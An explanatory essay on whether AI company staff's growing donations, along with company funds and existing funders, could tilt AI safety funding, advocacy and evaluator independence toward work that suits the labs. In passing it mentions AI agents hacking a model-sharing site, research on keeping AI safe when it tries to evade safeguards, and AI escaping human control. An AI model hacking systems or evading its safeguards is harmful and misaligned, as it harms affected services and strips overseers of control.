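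Cerón Uribe told WIRED that he had spent four years at OpenAI researching ways to reduce AI's harms to society. He came to worry that this research would be wasted unless rules held companies accountable. His technical work seems to have led him toward a policy grant that his company's president would have opposed.

These gifts are good evidence that some staff don't follow their leaders, but weaker evidence that they would fund work against their company's interests. OpenAI says that it has given nothing to super PACs and that Brockman's support was personal. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives were publicly calling for federal safety rules by October. Brockman also isn't the chief executive. Sam Altman is, and he gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who in 2026 introduced a bill to regulate AI. OpenAI staff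 gave Warner another $18,000. If their giving is compared only with Altman's gift, OpenAI staff look much like the employees in Babenko's study.

Their gifts to Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco, are better evidence. As a California state senator, he wrote an AI regulation bill that OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed. Seventeen OpenAI employees gave him a total of $93,000. But the sums were small, and helping a candidate win a seat in Congress has little effect on the value of OpenAI shares.

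The staff also influenced Brockman. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside the company. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal Slack messages to describe the politics behind his retreat. The planned gift was more than 40 times the $584,000 that staff gave to Bores, Wiener and the two groups supporting Bores. For these employees, internal protest may have mattered more than donations did.

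The risk to their jobs was probably small. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such workers' talents are hard to replace and their jobs are presumably secure. An employee who is easier to replace might be more careful.

### Anthropic staff alongside their company

At Anthropic, staff and leaders backed the same side. Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May 2026 to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, and five of his employees gave it a total of $2.2 million. The company has funded its sister organisation, Public First Action. Forty-five employees gave directly to Bores.

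Loyalty would explain this pattern, and so would self-interest, if Anthropic expects to cope with new rules more easily than its competitors. But the staff may also believe in regulation for reasons unrelated to their employer. Gifts from other companies' staff help separate these explanations. The table combines Mission Local's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI with Transformer's for Google.

| Employer | Staff gifts to Bores | Staff gifts to Wiener |
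| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $254,000 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $86,000 | $93,000 |
| Google | $74,000 | $80,000 |

People at three competing companies gave to the same two candidates, although Brockman was funding Bores's opponents. Anthropic's donors would therefore probably have liked these candidates wherever they worked. Loyalty to Anthropic may help explain why they gave so much more than donors at the other companies, even though Google employs many times as many people. But the difference could also arise because Anthropic hired more heavily from the AI safety community and its staff have become very rich.

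Gifts to Anthropic's political committee, AnthroPAC, are a clearer sign of trust in the company. Only staff fund it, and nobody may give more than $5,000. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, employees had contributed $119,019 by late May 2026, before the committee had chosen any candidates, so they were in effect letting their employer choose for them. The total later reached about $360,000, or 7% of the $5.29 million in AI-related political gifts that Transformer's tracker attributes to people at Anthropic.

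Amodei and six employees gave about $4.1 million, or 78%, of that $5.29 million to Public First, its two affiliated super PACs and a group supporting Bores. Only about 70 people had given directly to candidates by the end of March, judging from Transformer's total and its average per donor. They equal little more than 1% of Anthropic's current staff. Many employees who aren't US citizens can't legally give.

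The donors also have unusual jobs. Transformer noted that many of OpenAI's largest donors appear to work in areas related to AI safety. The filings contain mistakes too, such as $17,500 credited to an OpenAI employee who had left for Anthropic in 2024. The filings are therefore a poor guide to what the other half or so of Anthropic's staff who have pledged shares will support.

The filings also can't show what Anthropic's donors would do if their views conflicted with the company's. Public First wanted much the same laws as Anthropic, and Bores and Wiener are known for laws far milder than a pause. A better test would be whether staff fund groups that defend state AI laws against Anthropic's draft federal bill. Large gifts to those groups would be strong evidence that loyalty doesn't determine what staff fund. A lack of gifts would be weaker evidence that it does, because some donors may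 sincerely prefer a single national law.

### Charitable gifts leave few traces

Much less is publicly known about charitable gifts, which will involve far more money. The founders' pledges are public, and Amodei and two colleagues, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, have signed a pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. These registrations show an interest in giving but not which AI safety groups the employees support. The best-known large gifts from AI workers went to farmed animal welfare, which has little effect on their employers.

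Donor-advised funds are one reason so little is known about what AI company staff fund. When an employee puts shares into one of these funds and recommends a grant, the charity that runs the fund makes the payment. The charity must publish a list of the organisations it supports, but it doesn't have to say who recommended each grant. The recipient may not know either. A private foundation, by contrast, has to list its own grants publicly. Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4) can usually keep their donors' names private, so the public record may also miss gifts for lobbying.

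This secrecy makes bias harder to detect. If a thousand employees each gave $1 million through such accounts and nearly all of it went to projects that suited their employer, outsiders might see only that those projects were growing quickly. They couldn't tell whether staff were favouring their employer or independent donors had also found the work valuable.

But secrecy may also reduce the bias. Colleagues can look up an employee's political donations, while a grant to a pause group through a donor-advised fund can stay private. A donor who fears for her job may therefore give more to charitable work critical of her company than employees' political donations suggest. Anonymity would not correct a sincere but self-serving belief that the company is right.

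### Donors who have left

Some of the people who disagree most strongly with AI companies no longer work for them. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. On the day the company went public, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

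Other staff resigned in 2026 over military work. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over its agreement with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, publicly resigned from Google DeepMind in July over its Pentagon contract.

Resigning usually means giving up a salary and any shares not yet earned, so it is stronger evidence of independence from an employer than a $7,000 gift to a candidate. But people generally keep shares they have already earned. A former employee with $10 million in shares would face the same losses on them from a successful pause campaign as the current employee in the earlier example, though her job would no longer be at risk. She would have to sell the shares to remove the financial stake.

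Leaving can change her other motives in either direction. Her loyalty may fade once she no longer sees her colleagues every day, or survive because many of them are still friends. She may resent the company and overrate its critics. Like people who stay, she may also want to believe she made the right choice.

Former staff are a selected group too. If people leave because they think the company is dangerous, their honest mistakes will tend to lean the opposite way from those of people who stay. Suppose current staff would give policy work 8 points too little and former staff 8 points too much. These errors would cancel if the two groups had equal budgets. But if current staff had nine times as much to give, the two groups together would still give policy work 6.4 points too little, so a few well-known resignations would barely shift the total.

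People who leave an AI company don't always become independent of the industry. Anthropic's seven founders all left OpenAI. Jan Leike also left, complaining that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, then joined Anthropic and led its alignment science team until May 2026. He gave $400,000 to Public First and $200,000 to its two affiliated super PACs. His departure from OpenAI shows that he was willing to break with an employer, but his later gifts matched Anthropic's position.

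A donor who disagrees with their company may also have been independent of it before leaving. Turner gave at least half of the about $19,000 that Mission Local traced from four DeepMind employees to Wiener's campaign. The filings end in June 2026, so he apparently gave the money before he announced his resignation. He told Mission Local that one of his worries was that no US law required AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. If gifts like his come mostly from people who are already close to leaving, a company's remaining staff will become less critical of it as those people go.

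Former employees soon lose their early knowledge of new models, but they keep their technical judgement and their understanding of the company. A former employee who left recently and has sold her shares is probably better placed than a current one to choose research questions or outside monitors. A current employee has the advantage when the grant depends on what the next model can do.

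## Would their money steer AI safety toward work that suits the companies?

If thousands of AI company employees each lean slightly toward their employer, their combined giving could change what people in AI safety work on. Critics expect it to favour work that AI companies can welcome because it doesn't threaten their growth. The main example is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Companies can use the results in their products. Critics expect little money to go to groups that want a pause in AI development, strict laws or public opposition to the companies.

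### How the field could tilt

Donors could steer AI safety toward work that suits the companies without planning to, if each funds what seems sensible to her and her colleagues. Transformer expected more funding for nonprofits whose tests feed into Anthropic's safety policy, for alignment research and for practical proposals on governing AI. It thought little was likely to go to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause; Evitable, founded by the AI researcher David Krueger; or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development.

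Researchers who need grants would then choose topics that lead to jobs, and founders would write proposals that donors like. After a few years, most people with experience in AI safety would have done work that suits the companies, and some of them would be advising donors. Even a donor with no ties to any company would hear from nearly every expert that technical research is the best use of her money.

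Some lab-friendly grants may also add little, because the company would have paid for the work itself. Anthropic says that its safety research has commercial value. Suppose a donor is considering a $1 million study, and there is a 70% chance that a company would have funded it without her. On average, her grant adds only $300,000 of research and frees $700,000 of the company's money for other uses, possibly including building more powerful AI. To match a grant to a pause group that no company would fund, the study would have to do more than three times as much good per dollar.

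The donors could reasonably reply that an engineer will waste less money if she gives to what she understands. She can tell a strong alignment proposal from a weak one, but may have no idea whether a lobbying plan will work. Safety methods also reduce risk only if companies use them, so a company's interest in a project is a point in the project's favour. Even a pause would require technical work, since researchers would have to make advanced systems safe before it ended, and inspectors would need ways to catch cheating. Technical research could therefore be valuable whether or not campaigns for a pause succeed.

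Expertise explains why one engineer might give only to technical research, but not why most of the field's money should go there. It is also hard to tell expertise from self-interest when both favor the same grant. Some technical projects make this easier, such as research showing that a safety method used by the donor's employer doesn't work. Staff are well qualified to judge that research, and their employer may dislike the result. If they fund it generously, expertise better explains their interest in technical work.

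Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is one encouraging example. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donors paid for tests that could embarrass their employers. But Anthropic can also cite outside testing as a sign that it is responsible, so even this work partly suits the company.

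### Two views of good safety work

Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's revised safety policy in February 2026, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. The case for them is that burdensome safety measures may cause a company to fall behind a less careful one, while competitors can more easily copy lighter ones. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its commitment to pause by itself under certain conditions.

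Karnofsky's job at Anthropic can't have created his doubts about some kinds of pause, because he expressed them before he joined. In *We're Not Ready*, an essay from October 2023, he wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a partial pause. By then, though, he was already married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, takes the opposing view. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that Anthropic itself warns could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* reports that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).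 If the signatories are right, measures that let the race continue don't address the main danger.

The statement doesn't call for a pause or recommend any grants, and the signatories would struggle to agree on either. They include Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Leaders of all three groups that Transformer had expected to miss out on Anthropic money also signed. If an Anthropic employee now refused to fund MIRI, no one could tell from her refusal whether she disagreed with it, had shares to protect or was reacting to its president's public condemnation of her employer.

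Much of the disagreement is about what a campaign can achieve. Suppose that spending $10 million on a cheap safety measure has a 40% chance of getting every company to adopt it, and that the measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 1%. On average, the money cuts the risk by 0.4%. If a pause would halve the risk, a $10 million campaign would do as much good by raising the chance of a pause by 0.8 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so two honest people could reach opposite conclusions, and a stake in an AI company could easily influence someone's guess.

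### The accusation that the money spreads alarm

Some critics think that Anthropic-linked money makes people too frightened of AI, to the company's benefit. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a loop in which AI companies commission tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, charities pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear helps evaluators and regulators gain power. Bass (2026) argued more bluntly on X that as Anthropic's shares rise, funders who own them can pay for more alarm, whatever the facts about AI, and that the company hopes for rules that will protect it from competition.

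Parts of this are accurate. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports early-career reporters and publishes Transformer, has had fellows at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Coefficient Giving is one of the center's funders. Anthropic's policy spending can also serve its commercial interests. In explaining its gift to Public First Action, Anthropic called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and curbs on "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both policies would hold back its Chinese competitors, though many people with no stake in Anthropic support them on national security grounds.

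Other parts of the critics' argument are weak. Bass wrote that the evaluator METR depends on Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake. But METR lists more than a dozen funders and names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds. A donor's wish to publicise a danger also doesn't make the danger smaller, so to show that the alarm is excessive, the critics would have to find errors in the tests themselves.

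Alarm is also risky for Anthropic. Moderate alarm might lead to rules that it can meet more easily than smaller companies can, but greater alarm could lead to a pause, and Anthropic would lose far more from a pause than it would gain from its competitors' difficulties. A purely self-interested company would therefore support evaluators, moderate rules and some press coverage, and avoid groups that want to stop AI development. Critics of lab-friendly giving predict roughly the same pattern, so the two accusations are more compatible than they look. Large gifts from staff to pause groups would be evidence against both.

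### Tax rules favour research over campaigns

Even an unbiased employee has reasons to give less to campaigns. Charities run donor-advised funds, and US law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates, so shares held in these funds can't pay for an election campaign. They can't easily support an advocacy group either, because the charity running the fund would have to make sure that the group spent the money only on charitable purposes, and many refuse to make such grants at all.

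Even before the shares enter an account, Anthropic employees have a large financial incentive to give them to charities rather than advocacy groups. Suppose a longer-serving employee has shares worth $1 million. If she gives them to a charity and the deduction saves her $400,000 in tax, the gift costs her $600,000. Anthropic's match brings the total to $4 million, so the charity gets $6.67 for each dollar she gives up. If she gives the shares to an advocacy group instead, she gets no deduction and, assuming the match covers only charitable gifts, no match, so the group gets $1 for each dollar she gives up. The two gifts would look equally attractive to her only if she thought the group did almost seven times as much good per dollar. For a newer employee, whose shares Anthropic matches one for one, the group would have to do more than three times as much good.

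Charities can do some lobbying themselves. Under the spending test that many of them choose, a charity may spend 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying and lower percentages of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5 million a year can spend up to $400,000 on lobbying. A donor who wants a particular bill to pass can therefore help somewhat through a donor-advised fund, but the charity has to spend most of each gift on something else.

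The tax rules allow a charity to publish research in favour of a pause, explain the idea to the public and organise protests, as long as it stays within the lobbying limits and out of elections. So if staff give generously to alignment research from their donor-advised funds but nothing to charities that argue for a pause, the tax rules don't explain the difference.

Staff can also fund politics from their salaries or the shares they keep, and some already do. But their known political gifts equal less than 0.01% of the $66 billion in staff pledges and company match. Unless that changes, tax rules will shape most of what they give.

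### Who controls the companies' funds

Since Anthropic wholly owns its Public Benefit Fund, control of the fund depends on who chooses the company's board. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the founders' special share gives them a majority in the vote for three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, elects the other four. The trustees choose their own successors, and one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

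The founders therefore can't appoint a majority of the board that oversees the fund. But the board also oversees Anthropic's business, and it isn't yet clear who will choose the grants. Canelakes reported that the company promised to disclose more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a charity, which gives Anthropic a great deal of freedom. The fund has no duty to pay out a share of its assets each year or publish a list of its grants, and it can pay for lobbying. Anthropic said it chose this form to allow different kinds of giving. The company has banned the use of the fund's shares for lobbying or politics, but that is its own rule, whereas the law limits what staff can do with donor-advised funds. Anthropic can still pay for policy work directly, as it did with the $40 million for Public First Action, and its managers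 can then choose causes that the company supports.

The OpenAI Foundation formally controls OpenAI because it can appoint the company's board, but in practice the two are hard to separate. Transluce counts gifts from the foundation as money from an AI developer, on the grounds that largely the same people govern both.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to "technical solutions to AI resilience", meaning protections against AI's risks, much as the cybersecurity industry protects computer networks. Resilience could include valuable safety work, but limiting it to technical solutions leaves little room for funding groups that want to restrict OpenAI.

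These plans are better evidence of a bias toward work that suits the companies than anything yet known about individual employees. None of the purposes the two companies have named would obviously slow them down. Their grants may still do a lot of good, and neither company has published enough about them to rule out exceptions.

### How gifts change what nonprofits and researchers say

In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman, Brad Hackinen and Francesco Trebbi studied whether nonprofits that take a company's money start to agree with it. US agencies must usually invite public comments before they issue a new rule, and companies and nonprofits both respond. The paper compared comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with records of gifts from companies' charitable foundations.

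Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When the company's recent grantees had also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's comments.

These results don't prove that nonprofits changed their minds. A company may give to groups that already agree with it, and the money may just help them speak up. But a regulator who hears the same point from a company and a charity may think they reached it independently, when the company is paying the charity. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), four of the same economists estimated that only 6.3% of charitable giving by large US companies was politically motivated.

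Medical research provides evidence on whether findings tend to favour the funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, is a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 studies with other funding reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 manufacturer-funded ones would.

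The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who received which treatment. The difference probably comes from elsewhere, such as which drug the new one is tested against or how researchers interpret the results. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results. An AI evaluator could likewise run a careful test and still help a company, by testing for a danger the company has already dealt with or by describing a worrying result mildly.

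Gifts from AI company staff differ from corporate sponsorship. A drug company often designs the study it pays for and needs a particular product to succeed. Transluce's employee donors gave money it could spend on any of its work, and its policy forbids funders any editorial control. A large group of donors also can't easily coordinate a threat to a nonprofit. If a publication cost Transluce a quarter of its Anthropic money, it would lose 8% of its revenue. Staff donors therefore probably have less influence than a corporate sponsor, but their influence could grow as their gifts do.

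### Who accepts the money

Nonprofits that study or report on AI companies have adopted very different rules. The table shows four of them.

| Recipient | Money from AI companies | Gifts from AI company staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free access to models | Refuses them |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses it | Refuses them |
| Transluce | May accept it, but took none in 2025 | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
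| FAR.AI | Accepts up to 10% of revenue | No published rule as of March 2026 |

METR has become stricter about donations from AI company staff. In an earlier post, its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, said that METR was open to gifts from company staff, except senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of the most advanced AI companies.

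The wording may still allow some money earned at AI companies to reach METR. It doesn't mention former employees, who can own just as many shares as current ones. An employee could also give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, and METR receives money from Longview's funds.

FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, also limits only some sources of funding. According to *We are committed to transparency*, its 10% cap applies to for-profit AI developers and to charities acting for them. That should cover a company's own fund, but the policy doesn't mention large numbers of employees giving separately. Transformer found no published rules from the Center for AI Safety or MIRI on donations by AI company staff either.

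Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability. The arrangement caused a dispute when it became public, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. People had reason to trust the test less, even though it may have been just as good.

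Strict rules against taking money from AI company staff make it harder for evaluators to grow. METR's founder wrote that fundraising limited its hiring, because AI companies pay researchers so much. Suppose two evaluators each spend $10 million a year. One takes staff money and grows by 50% a year, while the other refuses it and grows by 10%. After three years, the first accounts for 72% of their combined spending. Most evaluations would then come from an organisation that relies on money from company staff, even if neither evaluator had changed its opinions.

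### Are the evaluators independent?

The dispute became more pressing in autumn 2026, when Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, said in an open letter on how this should work that companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that many of the forum's members didn't qualify.

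Bak-Coleman mapped the ties between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, the charities support the evaluators, and staff move among all three. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI and Longview and had helped found the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. He also applied a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

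He expected defenders to reply that some investors have moved their shares into charities and that some former employees have sold theirs. He thought this missed the point because the public has to judge the whole arrangement and can't examine each person's motives. That is a fair argument about trust, but a map of ties can't show that anyone altered a finding, and any small specialist field will have many such ties. The map also puts METR, which refuses gifts from company staff, in the same network as Transluce, which relies on such gifts for more than a third of its revenue.

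The rules in the table partly answer him. Transluce bars staff with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's systems, and it discloses relevant funding alongside its results. It wrote its policy to meet the forum's standard, which requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Transluce evidently believes it can meet this standard while taking 38% of its revenue from company staff, so meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is financially independent.

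An organization that refuses money can still depend on AI companies in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, partly because Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings before publication.

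METR's conduct counts against the harshest version of this criticism. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report and told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence, which an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably would not have done. But readers can't tell how much the missing evidence would have changed the conclusions.

### Worse evidence for every later donor

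Money that influences evaluators and critics also affects other donors' decisions, because those donors rely on what evaluators and critics publish. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI model has a dangerous flaw. An independent evaluator would detect the flaw 90% of the time if it existed and raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it didn't. If this evaluator reports no problem, the chance of a flaw falls to about 3%.

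Now suppose the evaluator depends on company staff and, perhaps without realising it, finds reasons to dismiss half of its alarms. When it reports no problem, the chance of a flaw is still about 13%. A donor who doesn't know about the bias will think the chance is 3%, and may move her money away from the problem.

Bias toward alarm does similar damage. If the evaluator still detected 90% of real flaws but raised false alarms 30% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that a warning pointed to a real flaw would fall from 69% to 43%. Donors would either spend too much on false alarms or learn to ignore real warnings.

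A second evaluator's report would add little if the same donors funded both evaluators and both dismissed the same alarms.

Biased evidence can still be better than none. Without staff money, the evaluator in the first example might not exist, and a donor who knew that it dismissed half of its alarms could correctly lower her estimate from 20% to 13%. Transluce's decision to publish its funding is useful because it helps donors make this kind of correction. But donors can't work out from a funding figure how many alarms an evaluator dismisses, so they could still correct by too much or too little.

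The damage would also weaken the case for waiting. In the earlier invented example, a current funder made 40 good grants per 100 at first and 55 after two years of learning. Much of that learning would come from evaluators, researchers and critics. If their dependence on company money halved the improvement, the funder would make only 47 or 48 good grants per 100, and new donors who relied on the same sources would also choose less well.

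## How well informed and how independent are today's funders?

Today's funders know more about possible recipients than anyone else. Their knowledge of the technology is good but mostly second-hand, and they can't always use what they know about politics. They rely on the same evaluators and critics as the new donors, and some have invested in Anthropic or have friends and relatives there. The largest funder isn't clearly independent of Anthropic.

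### What ten years of grants have taught them

Coefficient Giving has made AI grants since 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, and has seen how hundreds of projects turned out. In 2026 it recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which it had already supported for four years. That gave its grantmakers time to learn whether Epoch AI hired well and completed its projects, which a new donor would have to ask them about.

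Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists some of the funder's successes. Coefficient Giving supported Cybench, which tests AI models' hacking skills, and LAB-Bench, which tests them on biology. Evaluators now use both to check models before release. It also backed Redwood Research's early work on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to get around their safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute now does similar research. Coefficient Giving wrote the post to attract donors and chose the examples itself, so they don't show how often its grants succeed. But they suggest that grantmakers outside AI companies can recognise useful technical work early.

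The organisation has also done its own research on AI. Carlsmith joined its Worldview Investigations team in 2019 and later led it. The team studied how soon AI might transform the world and how fast, large and dangerous the change would be. Few engineers have years to study such broad questions. The team published long reports so that readers who didn't trust the organisation could check its reasoning.

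Some people at funders have had better access to AI companies than most of those companies' employees. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). Dustin Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Board members and observers can usually see plans and results that most staff don't, although they generally have to keep them confidential.

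Funders can also learn from the researchers they support. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and its grantmakers can ask Redwood's staff which problems now look most urgent. Staff may leave out confidential details, but their answers can still improve a grant before the full story is public.

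### Slow to act on what they knew

Coefficient Giving's best-known mistake was more a failure to act than a lack of information. It admitted that it had been slow to act on its belief that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. By 2025 it was "playing catch-up", and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a much smaller fund with several donors, had already paid for some of this work.

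The delay was partly due to difficulty in hiring senior grantmakers, and probably not to a lack of money. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, it paid out $377 million across all causes in the year to June 2024, while its assets grew from $5.9 billion to $7.9 billion. New contributions of $801 million account for less than half of that growth. Moskovitz and Tuna may also have given through other channels, but their foundation could evidently have funded much more AI safety work.

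An engineer who had noticed the same opportunity in 2024 could have written a cheque without waiting for anyone to hire staff. Her main advantage over Coefficient Giving would have been that she could act on what both of them knew, not that she knew more about AI.

Coefficient Giving also seems to have been late to expect rapid progress. The head of its AI and biosecurity work wrote in 2026 that they had shortened their forecast of when AI would transform the world, and that people who had taken early dates seriously looked "increasingly correct". Many AI company staff had publicly taken early dates seriously for years. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans for AI this transformative arriving within a few years, so the insiders' advantage on this question has shrunk.

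### Work that Good Ventures can't or won't pay for

When one funder provides much of a field's money, its mistakes matter more because few others can correct them. Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, but gives no percentage. It estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $168 million for technical safety, security and building up the field would then be 22% to 37% of the total. Its share would be higher if it made AI grants that this figure leaves out.

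Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the 2025 funding listed in the main funders' published figures and announcements. That total excludes private giving and may count some money twice. Longview, the next largest funder, directed about $60 million. Pollard reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said he doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new money arrives.

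Coefficient Giving recommends grants, but Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. It sometimes declines grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, including some to conservative groups that work on AI policy. Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party, so such a group could lose credibility with Republicans by taking his money. Coefficient Giving said that European policy groups likewise benefit from having European funders.

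Good Ventures has also stopped funding research on whether AI systems could be sentient. It no longer funds several groups linked to the rationalist community, including MIRI. That community grew up around the online forum LessWrong. Good Ventures may be moving closer to the community, because in 2026 Moskovitz helped fund Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that LessWrong's head, Oliver Habryka, announced.

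The law also limits what funders can do. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't support candidates, and it owes a penalty tax if it pays for lobbying. A grantmaker might know which bill matters and which advocacy group could get it passed, but still be unable to use the foundation's money for the campaign. Moskovitz and Tuna can fund political work themselves, but those gifts depend on their personal priorities.

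Coefficient Giving has funded policy research at several think tanks, and in 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. So its knowledge of policy is growing, and is probably better than one would guess from its list of grants.

Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reported that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal is weak evidence of that, because a grantmaker might doubt that the campaign would work. But Moskovitz and Tuna's investment in Anthropic makes the accusation harder to dismiss.

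### Shares in Anthropic

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article from the day of the listing. According to the article, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025, and those shares would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Some critics, including Bass, say it is Good Ventures, but the foundation's filings on ProPublica end in June 2024, before the transfer.

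The filings suggest that Good Ventures didn't owe its wealth to Anthropic in mid-2024. Anthropic was then worth about $18 billion, so shares worth $10 billion at the listing would have been worth roughly $120 million, or somewhat more because Anthropic has issued new shares since. Even if Good Ventures had owned them all, they would have been only about 2% of its assets. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it depends on Anthropic now. If the couple gave it the shares, its filing for the year to June 2025 should show this, because private foundations must list their large donors and investments.

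Even after the transfer, the couple may want the shares to do well, because the nonprofit would then have more to give to causes they support. If the nonprofit holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares, its expected loss from the grant to a pause group in the earlier example would be $5 million.

Moskovitz's public position goes against that interest. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Large grants to groups that campaign for a slowdown would be stronger evidence of independence than a statement.

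Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, which valued the company at $550 million before the new money. The listing valued it at more than 2,000 times as much, although early shares have gained less because the company has since issued more. Tallinn doesn't appear to have announced a transfer like Moskovitz and Tuna's, but his published grant priorities include speed limits on AI development, committees that could veto projects, off-switches, and laws that make developers liable for harm. Several of these would probably make his shares less valuable, so his stake doesn't seem to determine which policies he supports.

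Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded AI safety before his conviction for fraud, also invested in Anthropic. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, put in $500 million, according to Fortune. After FTX collapsed, it sold the stake for $884 million to help repay its customers. Some of the best-known AI safety donors of the early 2020s therefore backed the same company. Each may have had good reasons, but their investments suggest that many funders shared the belief that a careful company should build advanced AI.

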